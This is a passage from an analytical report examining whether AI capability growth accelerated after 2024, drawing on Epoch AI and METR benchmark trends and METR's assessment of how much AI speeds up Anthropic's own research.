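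Leaving out benchmarks that haven't yet saturated can make lifetimes appear to shrink when they haven't. Suppose that half of the benchmarks launched each year last one year and half last four. By the end of 2026, all the benchmarks launched before 2022 have saturated, with an average lifetime of two and a half years. Among those launched in 2024 and 2025, only the short-lived half have saturated, so the average lifetime of the saturated ones is one year. Lifetimes seem to have fallen by more than half, but only because the longer-lived recent benchmarks aren't counted yet. A fair comparison would measure the share of all benchmarks launched in each year that saturated within, say, 18 months.

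## Whether capability trends have become steeper since 2024

Plotting a measure of capability against time shows whether the slope has changed. This is a more direct test of whether AI progress has sped up than release dates or benchmark lifetimes, which cannot settle the question because they depend on decisions by companies and test designers. Epoch AI and METR both find faster growth since 2024, but the size of the change depends heavily on where the comparison starts.

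### Eight curves and a six-month test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's 50% time horizon, a combination of several mathematics tests (including the very difficult FrontierMath), and WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, a model has five attempts to write working code for an unusual machine-learning problem without outside tools. The researchers took the logarithm of the time horizon so that doubling at regular intervals would appear as a straight line. For all four measures, a straight line therefore means no acceleration.

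They fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | Progress has one constant rate |
| Two straight lines | Reasoning models and other models each have their own level and rate |
| Line with an optional bend | The rate is constant, or changes once if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented line | The rate rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount every year |
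| Power law | The rate rises as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | The rate rises by a fixed percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | The score becomes infinite on a particular date |

A curve with more adjustable numbers can nearly always fit past data more closely, so a close fit proves little. The researchers therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted data they had held back. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve missed the scores of later models. Then they added the next model to the fitting data and repeated the process until no models were left. They calculated errors over several periods, but chose in advance the error over the next six months as the main test. They squared the misses before averaging them, which gave large misses extra weight.

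Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But on any one measure, several curves with a rising rate fit about as well. The study therefore can't establish whether the rate changed once or keeps rising, and these possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

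The two-line curve also relies on hindsight. Nobody fitting curves in June 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI didn't release the first ones until September. By 2026 the researchers knew that this distinction mattered. Their result is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because companies haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test might have missed a real change.

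### Correcting for more frequent releases

More frequent releases can make a trend line steeper even when the underlying progress is steady. Suppose a company's best model improves by exactly one point a month. The company releases a model that scores 0 at the start of 2025 and one that scores 12 at the start of 2026, then releases a new one every month, reaching 23 by December. Its best public score averages 0 in 2025 and 17.5 in 2026, although its models improved by only 12 points from one year to the next.

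Epoch AI deals with this by interpolating. It draws a straight line from each record score to the next and takes a value from the line for every day. In the example, the interpolated score rises by one point a month throughout 2025, just as it does in 2026, and the apparent acceleration disappears. Interpolation also gives every day equal weight, so a month with five launches does not influence the fitted curve five times as much as a month with one.

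The researchers repeated the analysis with three other versions of the data: record models only, the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the best score available each day. They reached the same broad conclusions each time. More frequent releases may explain why progress feels faster to people who follow AI news, but they don't explain the steeper trend.

### How the starting date changes the answer

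In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for a single breakpoint in each trend. It estimated that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after, an increase of about 90% in the growth rate. It also estimated that the growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by 40% in October 2024.

The earlier rate is much less certain than the later one. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 for this comparison but advises caution about scores from before 2023. The table shows how the rate up to April 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo had the best score, depends on which model the comparison starts with. The rates in the table are calculated from only the first and last scores, whereas Epoch AI fitted a line to all the records.

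| First model | ECI | Points a year up to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 104.0 | 9.9 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 118.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 1.4 |

From April 2024 to November 2025, the same method gives about 17 points a year. The growth rate therefore rose by about two-thirds if the comparison starts with Gopher, fourfold if it starts with GPT-3.5 and twelvefold if it starts with GPT-4. However, the 90% figure is far less precise than it sounds. Gopher's score could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 110. At 82, growth before April 2024 would have been 19 points a year, and it would have slowed since then.

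METR's doubling times also depend on the starting date. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and published doubling times for both sets. It did not retest models from before 2023, so both figures in the first row use those models' old results.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) | Growth in a year, new tasks |
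|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

One forecaster could predict from this chart that next year's horizon will be about four times as long as this year's, and another could use the same chart to predict that it will be 17 times as long. If growth had been steady since 2019, the doubling times in the three rows would be roughly equal, so the shorter ones are evidence of a real change. But a later start leaves fewer models to estimate the trend from, and the 2024 row also leaves out 2023, an unusually slow year in which the March and November versions of GPT-4 both had horizons of about three and a half minutes.

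The doubling time since 2023 is about a fifth shorter with the new tasks. METR attributes the change to revised estimates for individual models rather than to the smaller number of models it tested on the new tasks. Its estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but it considers them an improvement. The change still shows how easily the choice of tasks can affect the measured trend.

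### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR's estimates are least certain for the newest models, which matter most for judging whether growth is still speeding up. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, testers need some tasks that it usually completes and others that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could set an upper limit on its horizon. METR estimated that horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

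Even if horizons double every 89 days, going from 5 hours to 66 would take 11 months. Judging from this result, Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore be well ahead of the trend or somewhat behind it. METR's David Rein warned readers that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too. Of the 31 tasks in the new set that take a person at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest.

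METR warns on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It added this warning on 8 May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports a time horizon of roughly 16 hours for that model. METR (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

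Horizons at 80% success are shorter, so METR's tasks can still measure them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd proposed using them to test whether Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. He expected an 80% horizon of around 6 hours, which he thought would amount to six months of progress in two. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the result was 4 hours. This is less than Todd expected, but four times the figure Naam gives for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier with a horizon of 1 hour. At METR's post-2024 rate, a fourfold increase would take about six months. This is some evidence of further acceleration, but it rests on two models from one company.

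### The index up to mid-2026

The ECI can measure stronger models as long as Epoch AI keeps adding harder benchmarks. Using scores up to August 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

There is little sign of a further change within that period. The record rose at 12.6 points a year from December 2024 to December 2025, and at 15.0 from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Over six months, this difference in pace adds up to only about one point, while each score is uncertain by two or three points in either direction. (In this edition Claude Fable 5 is slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, whereas in the scores used for the release records it was slightly behind.)

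On Anthropic's own version of the index, Todd says, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two, yet outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's index. He guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and more tasks in which a model acts as an agent. But the outside estimates came from converting Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, so the choice of benchmarks can't fully explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had been behind its rivals and was catching up, which would make its progress fast compared with its own past even if the model was on trend for the best models from all companies.

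### Whether growth is already slowing

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that often describes adoption, to the horizons of 15 record models. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

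This comparison gives the sigmoid an advantage. Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised errors in minutes, so the longest horizons mattered most, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The sigmoid also has an extra adjustable parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not make their own forecast.

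Later models provide a better test of the simple sigmoid, which was probably wrong within months. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's original estimates around then were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 for Grok 4 that July, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. The newest model in the fit, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was at 173. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later and reached 289 minutes on the same tasks, though its range included 200. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, and even the bottom of its range, 5 hours, is well above the ceiling. METR's new tasks account for some of the increase. But if they raised the ceiling by 55%, as they did GPT-5's estimate, it would still be only a little over 5 hours, less than half of Opus 4.6's estimate.

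Ge and colleagues also propose a second model that is harder to refute, in which the horizon is the product of two abilities, one from the base model and one from reasoning. Each ability follows its own sigmoid, with an inflection point in November 2024 for the base model and a projected one in June 2026 for reasoning. Until about July 2026, this curve gives nearly the same horizons as METR's exponential, so the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview can't show which curve fits better.

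METR estimates that Anthropic's own index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, Infobae reports. This later finding counts against a plateau, but it covers only one company, and METR cautions that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

METR rejects S-shaped curves because it sees no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That sensitivity also means METR's data can't rule out a distant ceiling, just as early adoption figures can't. Ge and colleagues point out that several advances that each level off eventually can together look like one smooth exponential. On their account, the trend continues only as long as researchers keep finding new advances.

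### Whether the scale creates the bend

An ECI point has no natural size, so an apparent change in the pace of progress could come from the scale. Suppose each point above 127, roughly the best score in April 2024, represents half as much real improvement as a point below it. The later rate would then fall from 15 points a year to the equivalent of 7.5, slightly less than the rate of 8 points a year before April 2024. Rankings alone can't rule this out, because every model would keep its rank. The size of a point depends on the formula that links capability to benchmark scores, and other formulas might fit the scores about as well but give points of a different size.

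The value of a point is unlikely to halve at exactly the score that models reached in April 2024. A gradual change is more plausible and could explain part of the bend.

METR's unit, an hour of human work, is easier to interpret than an ECI point because it has a meaning outside the test. The two methods are otherwise very similar, with METR measuring a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time a human needs. Naam's rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, that horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for the 50% horizon since 2023. The ECI's straight line and METR's exponential therefore seem to be largely the same trend on different scales.

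OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model in Epoch AI's table matched it until GPT-4.5, more than five months later. The order in which models reached that score doesn't depend on how much capability each point represents, so the jump that came with reasoning models is better established than the steeper slope that followed.

### Whether progress sped up outside coding and mathematics

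The three measures that sped up rely mainly on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that companies have deliberately tried to improve their models in these areas, where software can check answers automatically. This makes the areas well suited to reinforcement learning, since a computer can reward millions of correct answers without a person reading them. Because the three measures rely on the same areas, they aren't fully independent. If reasoning models are unusually good at problems with checkable answers, all three could show an acceleration that is much weaker elsewhere.

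METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons. It has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and when people, rather than an automatic test, judge the whole result. These weaknesses affect how much a model can do at a given time, but not necessarily how quickly models improve.

Some of the best data on messier work come from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Fitting a METR-style curve to each pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's recent trend.

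Naam uses a stricter standard, an 80% success rate, and is much less impressed. He estimates that agents meet it only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark scores would imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. The two results are compatible, because agents can improve a lot on long tasks they used to fail while remaining unreliable on short ones. Reliability also varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models.

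OpenAI's records start in 2026, so they can't show whether progress on real work sped up in 2024. Establishing that the acceleration is general would require measuring work without easily checked answers the same way before and after the change, and nobody seems to have done that.

### Whether the faster rate can last

Reasoning models improved partly because companies used much more reinforcement learning and partly because the models use more computing power for each answer. Both can grow very quickly at first, but not forever. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold twice before it uses the whole budget. After that, it can spend more only if the budget grows.

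Using more computing power for each answer also costs more money and takes longer. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Instant, a version for quick answers, scores 143.6, while the full GPT-5.5 from the same spring scores 158.7. The gap equals about a year of progress at the current rate. The two versions may differ in more than computing power, but customers who need fast answers probably get much less of the measured progress than the record scores suggest.

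If reasoning had provided only a single boost, scores should have jumped and then returned to their earlier rate of growth, but the record kept rising at 14 points a year for the next 21 months. That rules out a single boost. The faster growth could still last several years and end when companies can no longer increase reinforcement learning so quickly, and until then it would look the same as a permanent change.

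Individual models can also bring forward progress that would otherwise have come later. Todd notes that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. If Anthropic enlarged the model by more than it can normally afford, the next step should be smaller.

### The gap between ChatGPT and the change

The ECI's breakpoint in April 2024 came about 17 months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and METR's in October 2024 came almost two years after. Between the launch and the first breakpoint, GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, which suggests that the launch did not immediately speed up progress in the best models.

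The change fits the arrival of reasoning models better, but not perfectly. OpenAI released the first ones five months after the ECI's breakpoint, so they can't have caused a change in April. Non-reasoning models also seem to have started improving faster. In Epoch AI's table, their best score rose by 1.4 points from March 2023 to April 2024, then by another 10 points by February 2025. The rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models averages this slow period with the much faster one that followed.

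The breakpoint may be a few months too early, since it depends on uncertain scores. Companies may also have begun to use more reinforcement learning before they released models that reason at length. Epoch AI admits that it can't cleanly separate reasoning from non-reasoning models, because heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power for each answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months. A third possibility is that GPT-4 was so advanced for its time that other companies needed a year to catch up, which made the following year look unusually fast.

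The launch of ChatGPT may still have affected capability by helping rivals catch up. Anthropic's best score rose from 119.5 in July 2023 to 126.5 in February 2024, a rate of 11 points a year, while the overall record barely changed. This is consistent with the launch attracting money and competitors, although followers often improve faster than leaders anyway because they know what is possible.

The investment that followed the launch may also have contributed to the change in 2024. The trend lines can't confirm this, because there was only one launch and one clear bend, and almost any later change can be matched to an event if the delay isn't specified. GPT-4's release, 13 months before the ECI's breakpoint, would fit just as well. The evidence would be stronger if the companies whose funding grew most after the launch later had the fastest-improving models, or if spending on training sped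 up shortly before model progress did.

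## How much AI speeds up its own developers

Trend lines can't show why progress sped up. One possible cause is that AI is helping to build better AI. This matters more than the other possible causes because it could keep raising the rate of progress. Outsiders had little direct evidence of it until 5 November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI is probably the main reason. The speed estimate is uncertain, and the explanation is more uncertain.

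### What METR examined

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 members of staff. Besides training records and results from unreleased models, it received figures on headcount and spending on AI agents, counts of code changes and staff survey results, according to passages that thezvi quotes. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

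Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this conclusion to "well-specified tasks", roughly those with clear instructions and a checkable answer. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

This overall judgement draws on evidence that the public can't see. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the previous two years.

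| Estimate | Current pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

METR had some potential conflicts of interest. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to AI companies in future for criticising the redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

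### How firm the doubling is

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, which affects how much extra capability a model needs to gain another few points on a test. Changing this assumption moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

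The drop to 1.4 when METR includes other developers has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its own scores the better guide to real progress. METR doesn't choose between these explanations, so it's unclear whether the lower or higher figure is more accurate.

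Epoch AI's public scores provide a rough check. Among the Claude models in the table of releases, the best score rose by about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025, and by about 20 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The later rate is about 1.5 times the earlier one, which falls between METR's 1.4 and 1.9. But if the periods are divided at Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 instead, the rate falls from 17 points a year to 15. The acceleration therefore appears only if the periods are divided around the autumn of 2025, and a few large jumps strongly affect the result.

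Including unreleased models strengthens the case that the acceleration was more than a single jump. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming less informative as they saturate. Like the public measures, they mostly contain tasks with checkable answers, so the doubling may not extend to open-ended work.

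### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Other possible causes include better ideas, more staff and the use of AI. METR tentatively concludes that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

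The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to the pace itself. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, the increase is one extra year of progress. AI would account for 0.8 of that extra year, and without it Anthropic would still make 1.2 years of progress. AI's contribution is then to raise the pace from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7. If the overall acceleration is only 1.3, the same share implies that AI raises the pace by a factor of about 1.2, and if it is 3, by about 2.1. (Researchers also had some help from AI before October 2025, and the calculation leaves that out.)

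The 80% seems hard to confirm. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that it was fairly confident the speed-up in 2025 came from factors other than AI, but that AI had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going. That would mean the original causes faded and AI arrived in time to replace them. This is possible, since new training methods often bring large gains at first and smaller ones later. But the benchmark scores would look the same if the original causes had continued, and nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have gone in 2026 without AI.

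One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now try many more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. They knew the work better than METR did, so their disagreement is a good reason to treat the 80% as an informed guess.

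### Why staff feel much faster than the company is

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji to vote on how much AI sped up their own work. In October, they estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to the Indian Express. But METR estimates a speedup of about two times for the company as a whole, and AI would account for only part of that.

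Both figures could be roughly right, because speeding up one part of a project leaves the rest as slow as before. Suppose researchers spend 50 days of a 100-day project writing code and analysing results, and the other 50 waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times as fast, that work takes about 4 days, but the whole project still takes about 54, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast.

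In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The table applies this formula to the gains staff reported for Claude Mythos 5 and the October model. The last column shows the result if AI did its share of the work instantly.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 6 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instantly |
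|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10.0 |

If AI speeds up half of the work on a project, doubling the speedup on that half from 6 times to 12 times makes the whole project only 8% faster. Extending the 12-times speedup to three-quarters of the work then makes the project more than 70% faster. Staff polls about individual speed therefore measure a gain that soon matters little to the company's overall pace, while the share of the work that AI can help with matters more and more.

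A 12-fold gain would need to apply to about 45% of the work to produce a company-wide factor of 1.7. But the staff were estimating their productivity gains across their whole jobs, not just the parts that suit AI. If they were right, the slow 55% must consist mostly of things no employee does, such as waiting for chips. That share seems high, so it's more likely that the slow parts are smaller and that the staff also overestimated their gains.

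People could overestimate how much AI speeds them up by counting work they would not otherwise have done. A researcher might use AI to make a detailed chart in an hour that would have taken 12 hours by hand. This feels like a 12-fold gain, but the researcher would have skipped the chart without AI. The true gain is the value of the chart minus the hour spent making it. For this reason, METR (2026) asked survey respondents separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of what they produced. METR warns that people struggle to answer such complicated numerical questions accurately.

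Researchers who try more ideas face a similar problem. If they used to test the most promising tenth of their ideas and can now test all of them, they run ten times as many experiments, but most of the extra ones are less promising. The experiments also compete for the same chips, so each may have to wait longer.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) reaches a higher estimate from a different kind of data. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021 to 2024. In one formula that economists commonly use, coding and all other work contribute equally, and each can partly replace the other. Under that formula, eight times as much code yields about 2.8 times as much research per person (the square root of eight). Kwa argues that under standard assumptions, each researcher's output must have more than doubled.

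The calculation assumes that a line of code accomplishes as much as it used to. If AI agents take twice as many lines to do the same job, the effective increase is fourfold and the formula gives 2. If they take four times as many, it gives 1.4. Kwa says others at METR disagree with him. His estimate is for each researcher's output. A company with twice the research output may still not improve its models twice as fast, because it also needs computing power and further improvements may be harder to find.

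Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain could mean. On one strict interpretation, Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. People who click on an emoji in Slack probably don't have this definition in mind. The writer considered such a gain very unlikely, and would have expected transformative AI much sooner if it were real.

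### A trial in which developers misjudged their own speed

The best-known evidence that people misjudge these gains is a randomised trial by METR (2025), in which AI slowed experienced programmers down although they thought it had sped them up. Sixteen open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%.

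The developers in the trial used AI tools from early 2025 and didn't work at an AI company. They also knew their projects so well that they may have had unusually little to gain from help. The trial is therefore very weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's researchers can work with a model from October 2026. Its more lasting result is that the developers took about 1.5 times as long as they thought. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same proportion, their estimated 12-fold gain would be eightfold. An error of this size can't explain all of the difference between 12 and 2, so the bottlenecks must also matter, unless the staff were much worse judges of their speed than the developers were.

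METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 but reported the following February that it could not rely on the results (METR 2026). More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who volunteered, and some developers' records of how long they spent on each task were unreliable.

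The refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI halves the time five developers need and makes no difference to another five. The average saving across all ten is 25%. If four of the five who benefit refuse to give up AI, the average saving among the remaining six is only about 8%. A trial of this kind becomes less reliable as the tools become more useful. The refusals are some evidence that developers had come to value AI, but the earlier trial showed that people can like a tool that slows them down.

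An AI company could run such a trial on its own researchers, assigning them to take part instead of asking for volunteers. But it would have to take its best tools away from some of them for weeks and would risk falling behind competitors. Surveys are much easier to run, but they have not been very informative. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that a staff survey on model use offered little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

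### When Anthropic recognised the acceleration

Anthropic has a formal reason to measure its own speed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will respond to dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic doesn't think it is close to that.

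The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as making as much progress in one year as it would make in two at the baseline pace. It says this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, but not necessarily all of it, so an overall factor of 2 could meet the threshold even if AI alone contributed a factor of only 1.7. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

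In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

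The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been accurate if the factor had been 1.2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

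Anthropic's incentives were mixed. It was about to sell shares, and investors like rapid progress. But crossing the threshold would bring new safety measures and more scrutiny, and its chief executive was publicly asking the industry to slow down. So it's hard to guess whether self-interest would have made its estimate too high or too low.

In its filings for the share sale, the company admitted the limits of inside knowledge more directly. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had happened before. The delay is partly unavoidable because benchmark scores come only after months of research and training. By the time several models have established a faster trend, the faster research is well under way.

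On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

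This makes the determination a forecast, but outsiders can't score it because the filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts of how future models would perform but couldn't publish them because of the redactions. If Anthropic later released these forecasts, comparing them with the models' actual results would provide unusually good evidence of how well insiders predict capability.

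Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the company would share its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy. He also defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive. Zinner wrote on 12 November that he had found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

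Outside experts also seem to have underestimated the change. Thezvi says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's range is wide enough that Greenblatt could still be nearly right. But thezvi, who had no inside access, was not surprised, partly because he believed what the companies said about themselves. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

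### Whether the help will keep growing

In September Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a systematic error in how Claude rates its own contribution would affect the result.

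The index doesn't measure speed directly. If Claude's 26% of the work took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, the work overall would go about 1.35 times as fast. Time spent supervising Claude makes the true gain smaller, while Claude's help with the work that humans still lead makes it larger.

Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The result depends heavily on which curve is used. If the February figure is taken as 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 50% in about February 2027. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches it in October 2026, and one with a ceiling of 30% never does. A ceiling is as hard to infer from early automation figures as from early adoption figures.

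The remaining work may be harder to automate. In its essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying out a well-specified experiment. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. Naam finds that agents at OpenAI and Google are reliable only on research tasks that take a few minutes. If AI can speed up only half of the work, it can at most double the overall pace, however good it becomes at that half.

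Even if AI gives its developers more and more help, progress may not accelerate, because further improvements may take more research to find. In July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR described a model of when this feedback becomes strong enough to sustain itself. If one step of progress takes 12 months and the next requires 50% more research, the next step will take less time only if research becomes more than 50% faster.

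| Increase in research output by the next step | Length of the next step |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15 months |
| 50% | 12 months |
| 100% | 9 months |

In all three cases AI could be responsible for the whole increase in research output, but progress accelerates only in the last. METR's estimate compares the past year with an earlier period, so it can't show which case applies now. A one-time doubling of the pace would fit the estimate about as well as a pace that is still rising.

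METR found no significant obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months in algorithms, data or the computing needed for training and experiments. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. Thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the obstacles, so outsiders can't check which ones METR considered or why its understanding changed.

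## Executives' public deadlines for AI coding and AI agents

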